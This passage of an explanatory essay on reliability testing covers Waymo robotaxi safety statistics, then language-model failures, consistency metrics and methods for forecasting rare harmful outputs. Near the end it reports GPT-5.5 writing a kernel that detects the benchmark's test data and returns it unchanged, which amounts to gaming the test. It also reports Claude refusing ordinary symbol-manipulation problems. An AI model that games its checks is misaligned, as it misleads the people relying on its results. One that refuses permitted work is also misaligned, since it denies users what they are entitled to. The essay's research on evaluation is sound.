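None of the filings describes a test that the June software passed before the cars went back. Waymo could have tested it on the 13 known cases, and it probably would have passed. But as with the fitted line for road speeds, passing the known cases would not show how the software would handle a new arrangement of cones.

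### Fewer crashes per mile

By Waymo's figures, its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. The company reports 170 million driverless miles and says its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes with pedestrians (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*). This matches the 92% reduction on its website, since one thirteenth is about 8%. In June 2026, Waymo also gave a 92% reduction for crashes with serious injuries or worse, and according to Rivers, its figure was 95% by September.

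In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used a method developed by Waymo's own researchers. They compared the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA with police records of human crashes in the same cities, adjusting for the streets the cars drove on and for minor injuries that never reach the police. Over 56.7 million miles on surface streets, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark. The comparison excludes freeways.

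This difference is large enough that it would remain after a good deal of adjustment, even if Waymo had chosen a flattering benchmark. The Los Angeles Times independently analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. The analysis did not compare Waymo with human drivers.

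Koopman agrees that Waymo can credibly claim to be on the way to being safer than human drivers, but he sees limits to what its driving record shows. When the freeway service began, Baron reported his objections that Waymo had not driven enough miles to show that its cars cause fewer deaths, that it changes its software often, and that miles at low speed don't necessarily predict what happens at high speed. The freeway failures of 2026 caused no known injuries, but they partly support his point about speed, because more than 100 million miles, mostly on city streets, had not shown how the cars would behave at a coned-off freeway lane.

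### How a good average can hide a bad class

Waymo says that its cars reduce the types of crash that result from "human impairment, distraction, or error." A computer is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and avoiding the crashes that these cause can greatly improve average safety. These advantages do not help when the car's software cannot interpret a row of traffic cones.

The following figures are invented to show the effect on the average. Suppose robotaxis and human drivers each meet 10,000 closed freeway lanes in 100 million miles, and that one entry in 50 leads to an injury:

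| Per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes elsewhere | 100 | 20 |
| Closed lanes entered | 0.1 | 10 |
| Injury crashes in closed lanes | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| All injury crashes | about 100 | 20.2 |

Waymo's robotaxis enter closed lanes 100 times as often as human drivers do, but their overall rate of injury crashes is about 80% lower. A passenger might reasonably prefer a robotaxi even though a worker in a closed lane would prefer a human driver.

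Waymo reports no collisions from the school bus defect or the closed freeway lanes, so these rare failures add nothing to its actual crash rate. Crash counts and traffic violation counts are different test oracles. If crashes are the only measure, passing a loading school bus counts as a success as long as the car hits no one.

Robotaxis also tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three on each of two days in November. People misread cones for different reasons, so the next driver may get it right. Cars with identical software are likely to repeat the mistake at the same place, much as the backup flight plan computer stopped on the same plan as the first. Their miles are therefore not fully independent tests, and a large fleet provides less evidence than the same number of independent miles would.

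### How many miles a safety claim needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, to bring the 95% upper bound on their own death rate down to this level, the cars would have to drive

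3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Waymo's 170 million miles fall short of this. At the human rate, 170 million miles would bring 1.85 deaths on average, and the chance of none would be e^(−1.85), or about 16%. So even if nobody had died, a fleet no safer than the average driver could have had the same record by luck.

Estimating the death rate precisely takes many more miles than showing that it is below a given limit. A count of n random events has a typical error of √n, so its 95% margin is about 1.96/√n of the count. A 20% margin therefore requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are far more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate. This is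 why Waymo can make a strong case about injuries but not yet about deaths.

These calculations assume that the same driver covers all the miles. If a fleet drives 3 million miles a week and gets new software every ten weeks, each version drives 30 million miles before the count starts again. If nobody dies in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

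Restarting the safety record from zero with each new version is too strict, because most of the software stays the same. But nobody has a formula for how much of the old record should carry over, and the school bus defect shows why. Before August 2025, the feature for clearing the way had not produced this behaviour, so the earlier miles were an accurate record of safe driving. But they contained no sign of what the feature would do once the predictions changed. Waymo noticed the first known case about a month after the release date.

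### Testing scenes instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so engineers also test cars on catalogues of scenarios. A catalogue lists kinds of scene, such as a car cutting in or a lane closed by cones, and the quantities that can vary within each, such as speed, distance and light. A simulator then runs the driving software on many versions of each scene. If scene i occurs fᵢ times per mile on real roads, and the car fails in a share pᵢ of cases, the overall rate is

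failures per mile = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

Simulation provides the pᵢ, and the operational profile provides the fᵢ. In the invented example, a car meets a closed freeway lane once in 10,000 miles. If it never enters the closed lane in 3,000 independently varied simulations, the rule of three puts its failure rate at closures below 1 in 1,000, which means less than one entry per 10 million miles. Meeting 3,000 closures on the road would take 30 million miles. Engineers can also repeat all 3,000 simulations overnight after each update, so they largely avoid having to start again from zero.

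Past crashes are a natural source of test scenes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of the drivers. The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of those in which it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but they test the software on mistakes that people make. People pass school buses too, but they are unlikely to stop for one and then drive past it to get out of its way.

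A catalogue can also include the right kind of scene but omit the version in which the car fails. Kreitmann's list included construction, but the failure on 18 May may have required a combination of a closed lane, a gap between the cones and some other hazard that the car was trying to avoid. Combinatorial testing addresses this difficulty, which is greater here because each condition can vary across a range instead of being only present or absent. The simulated cones must also look enough like real ones to the car's sensors, or the result will apply only to the simulator.

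For California to lift its freeway ban, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News. The DMV will then decide whether the cars can return to the freeways.

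## Language models: small changes to a task and failures too rare to test for

A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Its users can type anything, so nobody can list the kinds of input it may receive the way Waymo's engineers can list the kinds of scene a car may meet. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most of these are nonsense, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber the examples in any test set.

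A passed test also proves less about a language model than about most programs. The model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word, part of a word or group of digits) and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so a second run on the same input can give a different answer. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers can vary even then. One reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other requests are running. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which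 one the model picks and all the text that follows.

### Tasks that a short program always gets right

Addition has a complete specification, and one line of Python correctly adds numbers of any length. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google asked models to add pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and to write only the answer. They used 100 pairs for each length. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer.

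Most of the errors came from adding misaligned digits or from carrying incorrectly, either by carrying a one when a column came to 9 or by failing to carry when it came to 10. These two kinds of mistake account for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. A tester who knew only the rules of addition would have had no reason to expect accuracy to differ between 60-digit and 61-digit numbers.

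Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum. It still made some mistakes, either because it ran no code or because it miscopied the script's result. The script is an exact fallback, but the combined system is not exact, because a network controls when the script is used and passes on its answer.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models can multiply three-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy without writing out any steps, but that even the leading models need to write out their working to multiply five-digit numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models without tools. Qwen3.5-2B solved 56% of 16,991 multiplications, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a person glancing at them would probably not notice. When the last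 digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even about 90% of the time. Checking only whether the answer should be odd or even would therefore miss most of these errors.

Models also make mistakes when the prompt tells them exactly what to do. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave models a complete algorithm for the puzzle to see if that would help. Raju and Netrapalli's *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026) also supplied an explicit rule for each move, and accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

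Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. They argue that small errors build up over a long text until a wrong token becomes more probable than the right one. If there are two main directions in which the model can go wrong, their formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. The usual assumption, that each step fails independently with the same probability, gives (1 − r)ᶜ instead. The table sets both formulas to 90% accuracy at length 50:

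| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 81% | 44% |
| 200 | 66% | 13% |

If errors accumulate, a nearly perfect score on short tasks does not show how a model will do on longer ones. Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula that assumes independent errors fitted their data poorly. Their own formula fitted most tasks well but failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. The formula did fit once the prompt prescribed a single method. Bie and colleagues, by contrast, found that errors in carrying were mostly independent, so no single formula covers every kind of mistake.

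A model can also fail silently on a long task. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a run in which the small model Qwen3-4B had to solve a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd was illegal. It was followed by 40 more lines of invalid moves and a statement that all the disks had reached the target peg.

Checking each step can prevent this. A system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It splits the task into single moves and has several runs of a model vote on each one. Without such correction, a model that makes one error in 1,000 moves would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 moves without an error and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000. As with N-version programming, voting corrects only the mistakes that the runs do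 not share. A short program solves the same puzzle exactly, so the result matters mainly for long tasks that nobody can program.

### School problems with changed details

Hand-written programs can solve maths problems in ordinary language only if the wording is very restricted. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school maths problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, perhaps because they had seen the originals in training. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The small model Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set of versions than on its worst. GPT-4o did only negligibly worse on the new versions than on the originals.

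The team then added clauses that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses reduced accuracy by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, the worst-affected model, and also caused a large drop for o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally, which is close to Marcus's view.

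Newer models handle small changes to a task much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems. Distracting information caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and not in o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Extra length does not seem to be the cause of these failures. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), adding a harmless filler clause changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points. When *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions with steps missing or unnecessary steps added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash still got 98% to 100% of the answers right.

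The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses harder problems, from a contest for strong high-school students, and alters how they are written in 13 ways:

| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude scored low because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, but a refusal may harm a user less than a wrong answer would, just as a flight plan program that halts is safer than one that passes on a wrong route.

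Despite this small loss, GPT-5.4 does not handle every change well. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to prompts at a rate of 10%. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy fell by 14.7 points on average, the largest drop among the leading models tested. Accuracy fell most on school maths problems. The study used only 100 questions per task, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the result is relevant to real use, where typing errors are much more common than deliberately rearranged contest problems.

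### Success once and success every time

A language model can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, so testers use two measures. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the share on which all k succeed. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and the probability that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ.

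Two models with the same score on one attempt can differ widely on five:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first model is better for a mathematician who can check each proof and needs only one that works, and the second for a company that can find out in advance which requests to send to a person.

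Real models fall between these extremes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested models on arithmetic in base 7, where 6 + 1 is written 10. On six-digit multiplication, R1-14B succeeded on 14% of first attempts and solved 84% of the problems within 32 attempts. If each attempt at every problem had a 14% chance of success, the model would have solved over 99% of them within 32 attempts. Some problems were therefore much harder for it than others.

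Small failure rates matter when a model does many tasks in a row. If failures are independent, a model that succeeds at 99% of tasks has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 without a failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measures *horizon length*, the number of steps at which the chance of having made no mistake falls below a threshold, usually 50%. With independent errors, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a horizon of 693. Each further nine in Karpathy's "march of nines" makes the horizon about ten times longer. If failures cluster, more batches of 100 tasks finish without any error, but the batches with errors contain more of them.

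Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in agents, which are models that act by using tools such as a web browser or a database. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks for an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeded in a share p of the attempts, its consistency on that task was

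(2p − 1)²

Five successes or five failures out of five give a consistency score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, had improved only slightly in two years, while accuracy had risen much more.

This measure can make progress look like a decline. An agent that always fails at a task gets a perfect consistency score. If a better version succeeds half the time, its expected score over five attempts is only 0.2. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from tasks that newer models have only just become able to do. This would also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Pass^k avoids this problem because it never falls when the chance of success rises.

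The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task five ways. Some agents did noticeably worse on the reworded tasks, although the newest models were generally a little more robust. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail with 20% probability. An agent can retry after an error message, but it gets no error message when it misunderstands a request.

Newer models also estimate their overall success rate better, but this is not enough to decide when to trigger a fallback. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is right on average, but its confidence does not show which tasks it got wrong. On the research tasks, agents had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest models were worse at it. This supports Koopman's doubts about relying on a system's own confidence to call for help.

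The severity of a failure matters too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. In the airline tasks, the newest agents broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model may answer billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so the model could still fail nearly three million times in a billion queries. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance of seeing something new, but not the chance of a particular harmful output.

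Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use information that a pass-or-fail test discards. A query that produces a safe answer today might produce a dangerous one once in 10,000 runs. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, either by running it many times or by reading the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad output.
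3. Convert each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p) and take the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to the number expected in use.

In practice, the line means that the number of zeros in the worst query's odds shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has odds of 1 in 1,000,000 and the worst in 1,000 has odds of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, or by a third, so the method reduces it by a third each time:

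| Number of queries | Chance of a bad output on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

Tests would have shown a failure at the first two sizes only if somebody had repeated the same query thousands of times. Small risks also add up across many queries, even when no single query is especially likely to produce a bad output. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%.

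Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings tested, 72% were, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by much more. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

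Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, because researchers can get it directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce useful instructions on more than half of its runs.

The forecasts assume that future queries will come from the same mix as the sample, which fails if attackers adapt or users find new uses for the model. They also assume that the straight line, fitted to only ten values, continues well beyond the data, and that testers know which bad output to look for. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond their evidence.

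The method would also miss a failure with a sharp trigger. FPRSA-R was certain to fail on a flight plan with all six attributes and had no chance of failing on almost any other, so its 15 million successes included no near misses from which to extrapolate. Randomness makes language models hard to test, but it also lets Jones and colleagues measure the chance of a failure before the first one occurs.

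### Outputs as rare as one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used very small models, with one to four layers, so they could check their estimates of much rarer events. They generated random inputs from exact rules and chose output tokens that the model produced for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran the model on 4.3 billion inputs to approximate the true probabilities of these tokens. They then tested each estimation method with only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

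The more accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which makes rare inputs more common in testing and then corrects for having done so. Take the earlier case of six independent attributes that each occur in one flight plan in ten, so that one plan in a million has all six and causes a failure. If the tester generates plans in which each attribute occurs half the time, one plan in 64 does. Each failure then counts with a weight of

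(0.1 / 0.5)⁶ = 0.000064

and 1/64 × 0.000064 gives one in a million, the correct rate. A few thousand tests are enough to estimate it. Wu and Hilton used the network's own gradients to find out which input tokens made the rare output more likely.

Importance sampling estimates a failure's probability as zero unless it finds at least one input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton's alternative doesn't need to find one. It records the network's internal values just before the output for ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the rare output. The method was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, and it relies on the two parts being independent.

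Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption tends to make estimates too high for rare outputs. Their own method splits the rare event into more common stages. If one record in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for six stages, the final probability is one in a million. The method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's alternative on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer one. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, Wu and Hilton's method could score better because it erred toward overestimates.

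These studies estimate the chance that a tiny model will output one particular token when given random strings of tokens. But a harmful action by an agent may take hundreds of steps, and nobody can write down the exact distribution of what people will ask. Jones and colleagues' method is less exact, but it can use real queries and whole answers.

### Programs that language models write

A language model can also write a program to do the work. The program counts as hand-written software. It runs the same way every time, and anyone can read it. But it is only as good as the model's interpretation of the task and the tests people use to select the program.

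KernelBench tests how well language models write GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The model gets 250 calculations written with PyTorch, a standard library, and must write a faster version of each. The benchmark checks each new program on random numbers between 0 and 1. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Stanford, added hidden tests with the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

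One of the calculations was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had the same dimensions as the test data. If so, it returned the input unchanged, which is correct for numbers between 0 and 1. The original benchmark accepted the program and recorded it as 374 times faster than PyTorch. The program calculated ReLU correctly for inputs with any other dimensions, so testing those would not have found the fault either.

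Other programs failed because of ordinary numerical mistakes, such as an unstable formula for the variance. The hidden tests alone changed the result on 11.6% of the problems, and the hidden tests and a fairer speed comparison both changed it on another 2.4%. Negative numbers exposed the most faults. A programmer testing these calculations by hand would probably have included a negative number, since the rule for ReLU changes at zero.

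The models could usually write a correct program. Each made five attempts at every problem. At least one of GPT-5.5's attempts passed all the tests, including the hidden ones, for 98.4% of the problems. But a developer who picked the fastest program that passed the original tests would sometimes have chosen a faulty one. This is a risk whenever people select programs by score, as with the database estimator that AI agents tuned to a benchmark's own queries.

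Four fixed tests cannot catch every shortcut. The researchers had two language models review 453 programs that passed all the tests and ran faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and the researchers confirmed that four of these exploited the test data. When they regenerated the programs without the test inputs in the prompt, these shortcuts disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether human programmers would make fewer such mistakes. People wrote most of PyTorch, but the tests used its outputs as the correct answers, so they did not measure its error rate. A fair comparison would give programmers the same instructions, visible tests and reward for speed, then run the hidden tests on their code. FPRSA-R and FFmpeg show that people also write programs that pass extensive tests but fail on unusual inputs. The ReLU shortcut is easy to spot in the code, where one line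 returns the input unchanged.
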